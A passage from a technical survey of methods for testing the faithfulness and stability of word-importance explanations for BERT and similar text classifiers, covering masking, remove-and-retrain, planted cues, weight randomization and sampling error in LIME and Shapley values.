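Crothers and colleagues studied the use of masking to compare classifiers instead of explainers. For BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four tasks, they replaced words with an "unknown word" token, in order of their integrated-gradients scores, until the predicted class changed. Fidelity is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens replaced by that point, and a text whose class never changes counts as 0.

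| Dataset | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Class never changed, BERT | Same, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

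The gap in fidelity between the two classifiers is widest on the Wikipedia comments, where they are almost equally accurate. About 91% of those comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment won't make it toxic. A good classifier should therefore keep its prediction, as RoBERTa did on 86% of the texts. BERT changed its prediction on 91%, presumably because it labels a row of unknown tokens as toxic, and so it got the higher fidelity score. The two classifiers hardly differ on film reviews, so the problem depends a lot on the task.

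Crothers and colleagues add that this procedure resembles an adversarial attack, which fools a classifier by making a small change that should not affect the text's class. When an attack replaced "vote" with "election" in a headline about a "recall vote" in Venezuela, BERT changed its classification from world news to business. Masking "vote" had the same effect. A high score can therefore mean that a classifier is easy to fool.

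Earlier work had suggested that training classifiers on such attacks makes them more interpretable, because their fidelity rises. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers this way and found no consistent pattern. On ordinary texts from Civil Comments, BERT's fidelity rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack. On film reviews it stayed between 45.4 and 49.9. Crothers and colleagues advise against using masking to compare classifiers, but still accept it for comparing explainers on the same classifier. Even that comparison may need caution, because Network A's reaction depends on which word is missing.

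### What the replacement decides

A comparison of explainers on a single model can depend heavily on what replaces the deleted content, as a study of images shows. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 explainers on an image classifier by removing the top-ranked pixels and filling the holes with zeros, averages, noise or other content. The explainers' ranking in this deletion test changed greatly with the filling.

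Insertion reverses the procedure. It starts from an image made entirely of filling and adds the top-ranked pixels first. This gave a steadier order of explainers, but Picard and colleagues don't take that as a sign of reliability. Most of an insertion score comes from the early steps, when the image is still very unfamiliar to the model, so explainers do best when their top-ranked pixels quickly make the image look normal again. None of the usual fillings both removed the information and kept the image familiar.

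They also prove that the best explainer depends on how the test alters the inputs, even for a linear model, where unfamiliar inputs do no harm. Suppose one input has a weight of 1 and a value of 5, and another has a weight of 3 and a value of 1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 5 and 3 respectively, so the first input matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the output by an average of 0.5 and 1.5, so the second matters more. Gradient times input is optimal for the zeroing test, and the plain gradient is optimal for the noise test. Making the altered inputs familiar would not settle this disagreement, because the two tests measure the effects of different changes.

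These experiments did not use text. Pham and colleagues' comparison of leave-one-out with input marginalization supports the same conclusion for text, because which method did better depended on how the test removed words.

### Remove and retrain

One way to rule out strangeness is to train a new model on texts that already have the gaps. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

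1. Train a classifier and rank the words of every text in the dataset, including the training texts.
2. Mask the top 10% of words in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its accuracy on masked test texts.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen words. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than random masking does.

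The new classifier has learned from texts with gaps, so a fall in accuracy should mean that information is missing. But accuracy may not fall if the remaining words carry the same information as the masked ones. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", and the new classifier can learn to use that word instead.

For an extreme case, take a dataset of ten-word reviews. Every favourable review contains "superb" and ends with "brilliant", every unfavourable one contains "dull" and ends with "clumsy", and the other eight words are neutral. A classifier can get every review right by checking only for "superb" and "dull". The correct list for that classifier starts with one of those words, and the other nine words tie at zero. If the software breaks ties by position, "brilliant" and "clumsy" come last. The retrained classifiers then have these accuracies:

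| Words masked | Random words | Plain ROAR, correct list | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 88.9% | 100% | 50% |

Under plain ROAR, the correct list looks worse than random because random masking sometimes hits both cues in a review, while masking by the correct list never reaches the last word. Madsen and colleagues' recursive version fixes this by ranking the words again after each round. Once "superb" and "dull" are masked, the new classifier has to use "brilliant" and "clumsy", so a faithful explainer puts those words first. The next round masks them, and accuracy falls to chance.

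Madsen and colleagues checked the repair on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same information about the class. Unlike plain ROAR, the recursive version matched the ideal removal order exactly. They then tested explainers on eight text datasets, summarising each result as the area between the accuracy curve and the random-masking curve. A figure of 100% means accuracy falls at once to the level for fully masked texts, and a negative figure means the ranking did worse than random. The table shows four of the datasets. The last, bAbI-3, consists of artificial stories with questions.

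| Dataset | Attention, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| SNLI | 36.5% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

No explainer was best for every model and dataset. Integrated gradients was the best of three explainers for RoBERTa on SNLI but worse than random for the LSTM on the same data. Attention did well for the LSTM on several datasets, which is a reason not to dismiss it outright. But this LSTM has only one attention layer, so the result is weak evidence about transformers. Most of the fall in accuracy came from the top-ranked 10% or 20% of words, so the lower part of a ranking is probably mostly noise.

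Masking can also reveal the correct label. The explainers score words for that label, so they may select "bad" for masking in unfavourable reviews but leave it visible in favourable ones. A retrained classifier can then learn that a visible "bad" indicates a favourable review, and its accuracy may rise. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make an explainer look less faithful than it is, but can never make it look more faithful.

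Retraining takes a lot of computation. Testing one explainer at nine levels with five random seeds takes 45 extra training runs, and each round requires explaining every training text. With LIME's 5,000 copies per text, one round on SNLI's roughly 550,000 training texts would take 2.7 billion classifier calls.

A bigger limitation is that recursive ROAR measures whether an explainer, applied to a series of classifiers, finds the information that the dataset holds about the class, not whether it explains the original classifier. In the example above, an explainer scores better for finding "brilliant", a word that the first classifier never used. The test is useful for choosing an explainer for a given task and type of network, but it can't show whether the list for a single text is faithful.

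### Classifiers that are used to masks

Hase and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by training the model on texts with gaps, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) build a full test on a similar idea in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text of the other half. The classifier is meant to work normally on complete texts and to treat a mask as an ordinary missing word. They call it a faithfulness measurable model because the deletion test can run on the classifier itself.

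They tried masked fine-tuning with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and report no loss of performance on complete texts, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. A few runs of the larger RoBERTa on artificial stories failed to converge. A classifier with no information should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. When they masked entire texts, classifiers with masked fine-tuning matched that baseline, while ordinary classifiers fell below it.

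An explainer doesn't mask words at random, so Madsen and colleagues also tested statistically whether the network's internal activations on the explainer's masked texts differed from those on randomly masked texts. Models passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. Passing doesn't prove that the texts are familiar to the model, because it means only that the test found no difference.

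The faithfulness test then masks the top 10% of words, ranks the rest again, masks another 10%, and so on, without retraining the model. The results for film reviews (SST-2) use the same scale as before. An "unsigned" ranking ignores whether a word counts for or against the class.

| Explainer | Masked fine-tuning | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (norm) | 40.4% | 26.1% |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 23.5% | 18.6% |
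| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2% | – |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3% | 32.9% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6% | – |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9% | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3% | – |
| Search for the best masking order | 187.3% | – |

Figures can exceed 100% because a signed ranking can remove the evidence for the right class and leave the evidence against it, which pushes accuracy below the level for a fully masked text. Leave-one-out did well partly because it masks words just as the test does, and the search optimises the test directly. Madsen and colleagues believe that masked fine-tuning makes explainers more faithful, and the higher figures for the gradient methods are consistent with this. But the two columns come from different classifiers, and the recursive ROAR figures are affected by leaked labels. Madsen and colleagues did not run the same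 test on ordinary classifiers because they held that masking would make it invalid.

Training the classifier on masked text also changes what the test measures. An ideal classifier trained this way gives the probability of the class given the remaining words, which amounts to averaging over the words that could fill the gap, as input marginalization does. The test therefore has the same weakness as input marginalization when words are easy to guess from context.

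Researchers at the company Guide Labs have since moved the masking from fine-tuning to pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that learns from the start by restoring masked tokens, so its training already includes text with missing words. The researchers argue that fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees because it has to change what a network has already learned. This account comes from the model's own developers. The masks in such training are still random.

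The main objection to this extra training is that it explains a different model. Hase and colleagues agree that a network trained on texts with gaps is a different network. They propose deploying that network, as do Madsen and colleagues, so that the tested model and the working model are the same. They also warn against preferring an ordinary classifier for its better explanation scores, since those scores may come from accidents of training. Their proposal is a good solution for a developer who has not yet trained the classifier, and it lowered accuracy by about a point or less on most of the datasets tested.

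It does not help with a classifier already in use. A tester who has to work with one can use the mask token or hide words from the attention layers, which did the least damage in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Removing only a few words also helps, as does first measuring the classifier's accuracy on randomly masked texts. If the classifier does worse on fully masked texts than guessing the most common class would, its scores for heavily masked texts are a poor basis for judging any ranking.

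## Testing against a known answer

Nobody knows the correct word ranking for a classifier already in use, so testers have to judge a ranking by how the classifier's output changes when they alter the text. Researchers can avoid this by building a case with a known answer. They can train a classifier to depend on a particular word and check that an explainer ranks that word first. They can also train a classifier on texts in which nothing predicts the label, or scramble a classifier's weights, and examine the explainer's output.

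### Planting a cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, designed a test for developers who are looking for spurious cues. They start from a sentence about a film in which a BERT classifier's score for the word "eastwood" was the highest of all words by the gradient's norm, the lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier was judging films by the names in the reviews would not know which list to believe. Their protocol has six steps:

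1. Choose a rule by which a cue determines the label. In the simplest rule, the token "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the cue at random positions, and label the copies by the rule. Add them to the original texts, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same type on the original.
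4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue. The first should be right almost every time and the second only half the time, which means that nothing except the cue predicts the label.
5. Rank the tokens of those texts with each explainer.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the cue.

The cue tokens don't occur in the original data, so no real text contradicts the rule. Besides the single token, Bastings and colleagues used two cues made of a pair of tokens. In the "token in context" cue, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a certain other token is also present. In the "ordered pair" cue, both "#0" and "#1" are present and whichever comes first determines the label. They also inserted one token of the pair into some original texts without changing the label, so the classifier was also trained on texts where that token was irrelevant. Real cues can also depend on more than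 one token. BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", but "3" by itself means nothing.

They planted each cue in SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, and trained a BERT and an LSTM classifier on each resulting dataset. All 18 classifiers got at least 99.7% of the cue texts right, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.6 points or less.

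Precision is the share of the cue's tokens that rank at the top of the list, in first place for a single token or in the first two places for a pair. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read to find the whole cue. If the two tokens of a pair rank first and ninth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 9.

### Which explainers found it

The table gives precision, averaged here over the three datasets. The LSTM has no mask token, so its "mask" baseline is an unknown-word token.

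| Explainer | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
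| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Random rankings of the LSTM's texts never had a precision above 0.10, so every method did better than chance. But the best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry a token's vector past each layer unchanged. They recommend the norm of the gradient over more complex methods for anyone who uses BERT and wants to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label.

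The settings mattered about as much as the choice of explainer. Integrated gradients did much better on BERT with a mask baseline than with a zero or padding baseline. With the mask baseline, using the probability instead of the logit as the target score lowered its precision for a single token in the toxicity data from 0.69 to 0.27. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. LIME improved as the number of altered copies rose from 100 to 1,000, but hardly at all after that. On BERT it usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, for example 0.88 against 0.62 for the token in context on SST-2. Bastings and colleagues point out that fine-tuning had included unknown-word tokens but no masks. All these figures come from one trained classifier of each kind and one run, so small differences may not be meaningful.

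The poor results for gradient times input on BERT seem to come from the signs of its scores. With the single-token cue in IMDB reviews, the method ranked the cue first in 59% of texts, but the mean rank was 106, so the average rank in the other 41% must have been about 257. Judging from the random rankings, these reviews have roughly 240 tokens in the LSTM's version, and BERT's tokenizer probably splits them into a few more. The cue was therefore usually either first or close to last, and ranking by absolute value would have put it near the top in both cases.

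Taking the mean of the gradient's entries gave similar results because of BERT's structure. BERT adds the vectors for a token and its position, then subtracts the mean of the sum's entries from each entry, so (1, 3) and (6, 8) both become (−1, 1). Adding the same amount to every entry therefore has no effect on the classifier, so the gradient's entries sum to zero for every token, apart from rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be largest where the gradient is large, as it is for the cue, but their sign is arbitrary. BERT also divides the vector by the spread of its entries, so scaling the whole vector has almost no effect either. If Bastings and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the whole vector and not just the word's part of it, gradient times input has the same problem. That would also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which only scales the vector, gave the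 same precision in all nine cases.

### What a planted cue leaves untested

A planted cue is much simpler and stronger than most natural evidence. Suppose someone plants a token C in the film review, so that the score becomes

score = 2S − 2B − N + 4NB + 10C

Leave-one-out, gradient times input and Shapley values all give C a score of 10 and rank it first. All three have perfect precision, although they disagree about whether "not" or "superb" ranks second. The test can identify an explainer that misses an obvious cue, but it can't distinguish between these three.

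Natural evidence is also often redundant. If the planted term is instead 10 · min(C1 + C2, 1), either of two tokens is enough to add the full 10. When both are present, leave-one-out and gradient times input give each token 0 and rank "not" first, while Shapley values and integrated gradients give each token 5 and rank the pair first. None of the three cue types that Bastings and colleagues used is redundant in this way, so their results don't show how an explainer would handle a review with five words of praise. Even using two-token cues changed their results. For the LSTM on IMDB reviews, gradient times input found every planted token when the cue was a single token, but its precision was only 0.35 when the cue was a token in context.

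In the token-in-context test, the verification in step 4 also can't detect a classifier that ignores the context token. Every text contains that token, so a classifier that looked only for "#0" or "#1" would still classify them all correctly. A faithful list for such a classifier would have a precision of about 0.5. Training discourages this shortcut, because the same tokens also appear in texts where they mean nothing, but testing the classifier on texts that contain "#0" or "#1" without the context token would check for it directly.

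*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen. Its authors trained an image network on pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the class. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures using only the objects at the edge, so an explainer that correctly left out the centre would have lost points. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. The film formula is a much smaller example of the same approach. They add that a method that fails on such a network can't be faithful for every model of that type, but that passing doesn't prove a method is faithful for all of them.

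An explainer could also pass the planted-cue test by ranking any rare token first. To rule this out, a tester can insert the same tokens into training texts regardless of label and train another classifier on those texts. The tokens do not help this classifier predict the label, so the explainer should not rank them first.

### Texts with nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp and colleagues took the opposite approach, using random strings with random labels. They made three artificial datasets, each with 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts of 20 tokens. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, one mixed full stops and commas, and in the third each text was a random ordering of the same punctuation marks. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on each dataset from ten random seeds, and the classifiers did no better than chance. For each test text, they recorded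 which token each of six explainers ranked first. Because the labels are random, the top ranks should be spread evenly over many texts.

They measure unevenness with the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions P and Q:

JS = √[ ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ], where M = (P + Q)/2

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explainer that puts a full stop first in 60% of texts and a comma in 40% is 0.09 from an even split. One that always chooses the full stop is 0.56 away, and one that always chooses the first of 20 positions is 0.92 away. Scores for token type and position are therefore on different scales, and so are the token-type scores of different datasets. The three measures of bias all use this distance:

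- Bias-cons is the average distance between the choices an explainer makes for classifiers trained from different seeds. A low value means that its preferences are consistent.
- Bias-agg is the distance between its choices, pooled over all ten seeds, and an even spread.
- Bias-attr is its average distance from the other five explainers.

The next table gives Bias-agg, averaged here over the three datasets. It is best read down the columns.

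| Explainer | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, without the input factor | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, with the input factor | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

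The plain gradient has the highest value in every column, but its position bias varied greatly with the texts. On ModernBERT the bias was 0.66 for strings of full stops and commas, where the gradient strongly favoured the first token, but only 0.05 for the strings of different punctuation marks. The gradient's good result with planted cues is consistent with this, because a strong cue can outweigh a preference that appears when all the scores are close.

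Kamp and colleagues found that ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, while BERT had less token-type bias in 15 of 18. On average, ModernBERT's position preferences were also more consistent between seeds (Bias-cons of 0.21 against 0.26), while BERT's token-type preferences were more consistent (0.19 against 0.23). Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two kinds of bias, but with only two models, each could simply be better in one respect. The explainers show no such trade-off, since the gradient is the worst on both kinds of bias.

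It is harder to tell whether the bias comes from the model or the explainer. Random labels ensure that a token's position carries no information about the label, but a network trained on 8,000 such texts may still have learned to react to the first token. A faithful explainer would then rank that token first. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that Bias-agg mixes the model's bias with the explainer's. They introduced Bias-attr because a bias that came only from the model should appear in every explainer. But explainers can also differ because they measure different things, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do on the film review. A more direct check would be to change the first token and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

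Kamp and colleagues also report that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the gradient's bias. Their text swaps the two definitions, describing sufficiency as the effect of removing the top token and comprehensiveness as the effect of removing everything else, but their formulas are the standard ones, so the results are usable. For the strings of punctuation marks, the averages lay between −0.07 and 0.01 for all six explainers. They conclude that these measures don't work on a classifier that has failed to learn its task. A simpler explanation may be that, according to their text, they tracked the probability of the true label, and the true labels here are random. A token that pushes the classifier towards one class raises that probability in about half the texts and lowers it in the other half, so the average should be near zero however strongly the classifier reacts. Tracking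 the predicted class would avoid this.

### Three causal sentences in every order

The same team then used real sentences, training classifiers to recognise statements about cause and effect, such as sentences with "because" or "as a result of". Each text consisted of three causal sentences or three non-causal ones, and the data included all six orders of each set. Each sentence therefore appeared twice in each position, so an explainer that always found the sentence with the strongest signal would choose each position equally often. The classifiers had F1 scores above 98%, so this time they had learned a signal that an explainer could find.

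BERT's top-ranked token fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT, Bias-agg was 0.01 to 0.03 on non-causal texts, but on causal texts it ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. The gradient was no longer the most biased explainer. On causal texts, the most biased was integrated gradients for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT, and each also differed most from the other explainers. An explainer's results on random punctuation are therefore a poor basis for choosing it for real texts.

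Any one of the three sentences in these texts is enough for the correct answer, so a classifier could depend mainly on the last one without losing accuracy. A faithful explainer would then favour that sentence too. So even here, the uneven spread could come from BERT rather than the explainer.

### Scrambling the weights

Weight randomization can test an explanation method without a planted cue or an artificial dataset. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test for images. The tester explains a decision, replaces the trained weights with random ones, explains the same input again and compares the two explanations. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and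 also one at a time. In a related test, they compared explanations from a normal network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them.

Leave-one-out passes on the film classifier. Shuffling the formula's four weights could give

score = −S + 4B + 2N − 2NB

The full review still scores 3, but the leave-one-out scores are now 2 for "bad", 0 for "not" and −1 for "superb". The list now begins with "bad" instead of "not". The explainer that lists words alphabetically fails because its list stays the same.

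Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back, gave almost the same picture however many layers of an image network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. The plain gradient's picture did change, so it passed. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation with the original stayed high when they compared absolute scores, but with signed scores it fell to about zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. Both methods multiply by the input, so bright pixels keep large scores whatever the weights are, and only the signs change.

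Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the test with integrated gradients on a BERT classifier for film reviews. After scrambling, the median similarity to the original scores was close to zero, both with and without multiplication by the input. They explain that a token's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding entries, whose positive and negative values tend to cancel, so little of the input remains visible in the score. The result is encouraging for integrated gradients on text but not conclusive, because they used at most ten texts.

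*More Than Words* (2021) compares trained text classifiers with untrained ones and reports that, in 10 of 12 cases, their top quarters of sentences overlapped less than their top quarters of tokens. Part of this difference arises because a text has fewer sentences than tokens. Two unrelated rankings of a hundred tokens have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.14 in their top quarters. In a four-sentence text, the top quarter is a single sentence, and unrelated rankings usually put different sentences first, which gives an overlap of 0.

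Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that gives every word a random score produces a new list each time, so it passes without using the classifier. An explainer that ranks the words in exactly the wrong order passes too.

A failure is stronger evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the version of the test that starts from the output. Scrambling only the top layers leaves the lower ones processing the text as before. A word that produces large activations there will probably still have a large effect on the output, so a faithful list should keep some of its original order. Adebayo and colleagues say that an explanation that ignores the weights may still carry information about the network's architecture. They present their tests as a guide to what a method can be used for,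 not as a verdict on existing methods.

The definition of failure can also be wrong. According to *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), an explainer fails if its lists for an untrained classifier are more faithful than random lists. But some words affect an untrained network's score more than others, and a faithful explainer should find them and do better than a random list. Similarly, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that infidelity stayed low after the network was scrambled, as one would expect if the scores correctly described the scrambled network.

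A failure is most convincing when there is an independent reason for it. Pham and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that input marginalization did worse than leave-one-out. The independent reason is that BERT, which input marginalization uses to replace the hidden word, often guesses that same word.

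## Stability when the explainer or the training is run again

Stability is easier to test than faithfulness because the tester doesn't need to know the correct word ranking. The tester only has to run the procedure again and compare the two rankings. This can mean rerunning the explainer on the same classifier and text, or retraining the classifier on the same data with a new random seed.

If two runs of an explainer on the same classifier and text rank the words differently, the difference is error, because neither the classifier nor the text has changed. If the classifier has been retrained, the difference may be real, since two networks can make the same prediction using different words. Leave-one-out has no sampling error, so any change in its ranking after retraining comes from the classifier. With LIME and sampled Shapley values, the change can come from sampling error, the classifier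 or both.

A tester can separate the two by running the explainer several times on each of several classifiers. Suppose a word's score has variance Vₛ between runs on one classifier, and its error-free score has variance Vₘ between classifiers. If the tester averages R runs for each classifier, the variance of those averages is

Vₘ + Vₛ/R

Averaging more runs of the explainer reduces its sampling error but not the variation caused by retraining the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares the two effects in small neural networks that classify tumours from 30 measurements. It counts a pair of measurements as unstable if their order flips more than 10% of the time. By that measure, 11% of pairs were unstable across 20 runs of KernelSHAP on one network, each with a new sample of reference data, and 87% were unstable across 20 networks trained from different seeds. Retraining mattered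 far more for these networks, but sampling error is much larger when a text has hundreds of words to score.

### Sampling error in Shapley values

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this error on two BERT classifiers in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. One predicts whether a Yelp review is favourable, and the other predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). The researchers explained 500 texts from each dataset five times with different seeds and compared every pair of runs. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between runs, the number of top-five words that two runs shared, and the time per text on an A100 GPU.

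| Method | Yelp, correlation | Yelp, shared top 5 | Yelp, seconds | MNLI, correlation | MNLI, shared top 5 | MNLI, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 89 |
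| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 128 |

Yang and colleagues chose 25, 200 and 2,000 samples because earlier work typically used those numbers. With 200 samples, two runs on the same Yelp review share about one of their top five words. Even with the settings that require the most computation, at least one of the top five words is still uncertain on Yelp.

The results with 25 samples are to be expected, because a 100-word review has 100 unknown scores and 25 altered copies give only 25 equations, so many different sets of scores fit perfectly. Another reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that single words and short phrases can strongly affect the label, and few copies contain any given phrase. A copy that keeps a random half of the words leaves a given two-word phrase intact a quarter of the time, and a given five-word phrase only 3% of the time. The correlation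 fell markedly even for texts of about 20 tokens, and fell further for longer texts.

Two runs can give words similar scores but rank them in almost unrelated orders, so a small difference in scores doesn't show that the ranking is stable. With 25 samples on Yelp, the average squared difference between two runs' scores rounds to 0.00, but the correlation between their rankings is 0.04.

The best method depends on whether the whole list or only the top words matter. On Yelp, 25 random orders give a higher correlation over the whole list than 8,000 KernelSHAP samples, but less agreement on the top five words. The random orders also need fewer classifier calls for any text shorter than 320 tokens. They still took longer in this experiment, which Yang and colleagues explain by noting that sampling by orders adds words one after another, whereas KernelSHAP is easier to run in parallel.

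### Sampling error in LIME

LIME's error follows a similar pattern, and it is easy to calculate for the film review if all copies have equal weight and each copy keeps each word with a probability of one half. Because of the negation term, the best weighted sum then misses every copy's score by 1 point. With n copies, each coefficient has a standard error of about

2 × (typical miss) / √n

With 5,000 copies the standard error is 0.03, so "superb", "not" and "bad", whose coefficients are 2, 1 and 0, almost never change rank. But a text with 25 separate phrases like "not bad" would have a typical miss of 5 points and a standard error of 0.14, which is enough to reorder words with similar scores. LIME's default weights make the error larger, because copies with many deletions get very little weight. So 5,000 copies may be enough for one text and too few for another, and the only way to find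 out is to run LIME again.

### How far down the list the order can be trusted

A correlation between runs does not tell a reader where to stop reading. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure called k-stability, which is the length of the part at the top of a list whose order is reliable:

1. Run the explainer many times on the same input (they use 50 runs), and estimate the distribution of each word's score.
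2. Rank the words by their average scores.
3. For each pair of words, draw the two distributions as curves. The distance between the words is 1 minus the area under the lower curve at each point divided by the area under the higher one. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.
4. Find the largest k for which every pair among the top k words has a distance of at least a chosen threshold. Conti and colleagues use 0.9.

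If both words' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and averages that differ by Δ, the distance is

d = 2 − 1/Φ(Δ/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A distance of 0.9 requires the averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

Sampled Shapley values for the film review illustrate this. The score of "superb" is always 2, but the scores of "not" and "bad" in each order depend on which comes first. Averaged over m orders, those two scores each have a standard deviation of 2/√m around their true values of 1 and 0. The table covers only the three scoring words, and its distance is calculated as if these averages were normally distributed.

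| Orders per run | Standard deviation | Distance, "not" to "bad" | k | Runs that rank "bad" above "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 2 | 19% |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 2 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.6% |

With 25 orders, a careful user would rank "superb" first and "not" second, but leave the position of "bad" undecided. With 100 orders, the ranking of all three words is reliable.

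The example also shows two weaknesses of the distance measure. First, the distance is calculated from each word's distribution separately, so it doesn't reflect how the scores vary together. The scores of "not" and "bad" always add up to 1 in this example, so whenever "not" comes out too low, "bad" comes out too high. As a result, 11% of runs with 25 orders reverse the two words, compared with 4% if their scores varied independently. Second, the distance measures overlap rather than order. The score of "superb" is a single spike at 2, which shares no area with a smooth curve, so its distance from "not" is 1 even with five orders. Yet "not" outranks "superb" in 19% of those runs. Counting how often each word in a pair outranks the other across reruns avoids both problems and needs no curves.

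Conti and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on four sets of tabular data, not on text. With a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for 74% to 100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical scores in every run, which they attribute to the large number of samples. The Yelp results suggest that this would not hold for long texts. Their more useful finding for text is that five runs usually gave about the same distances as 50, so the check can take little compute. They stress that an explainer with a high k is not necessarily faithful.

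### Retrained classifiers that agree on the label

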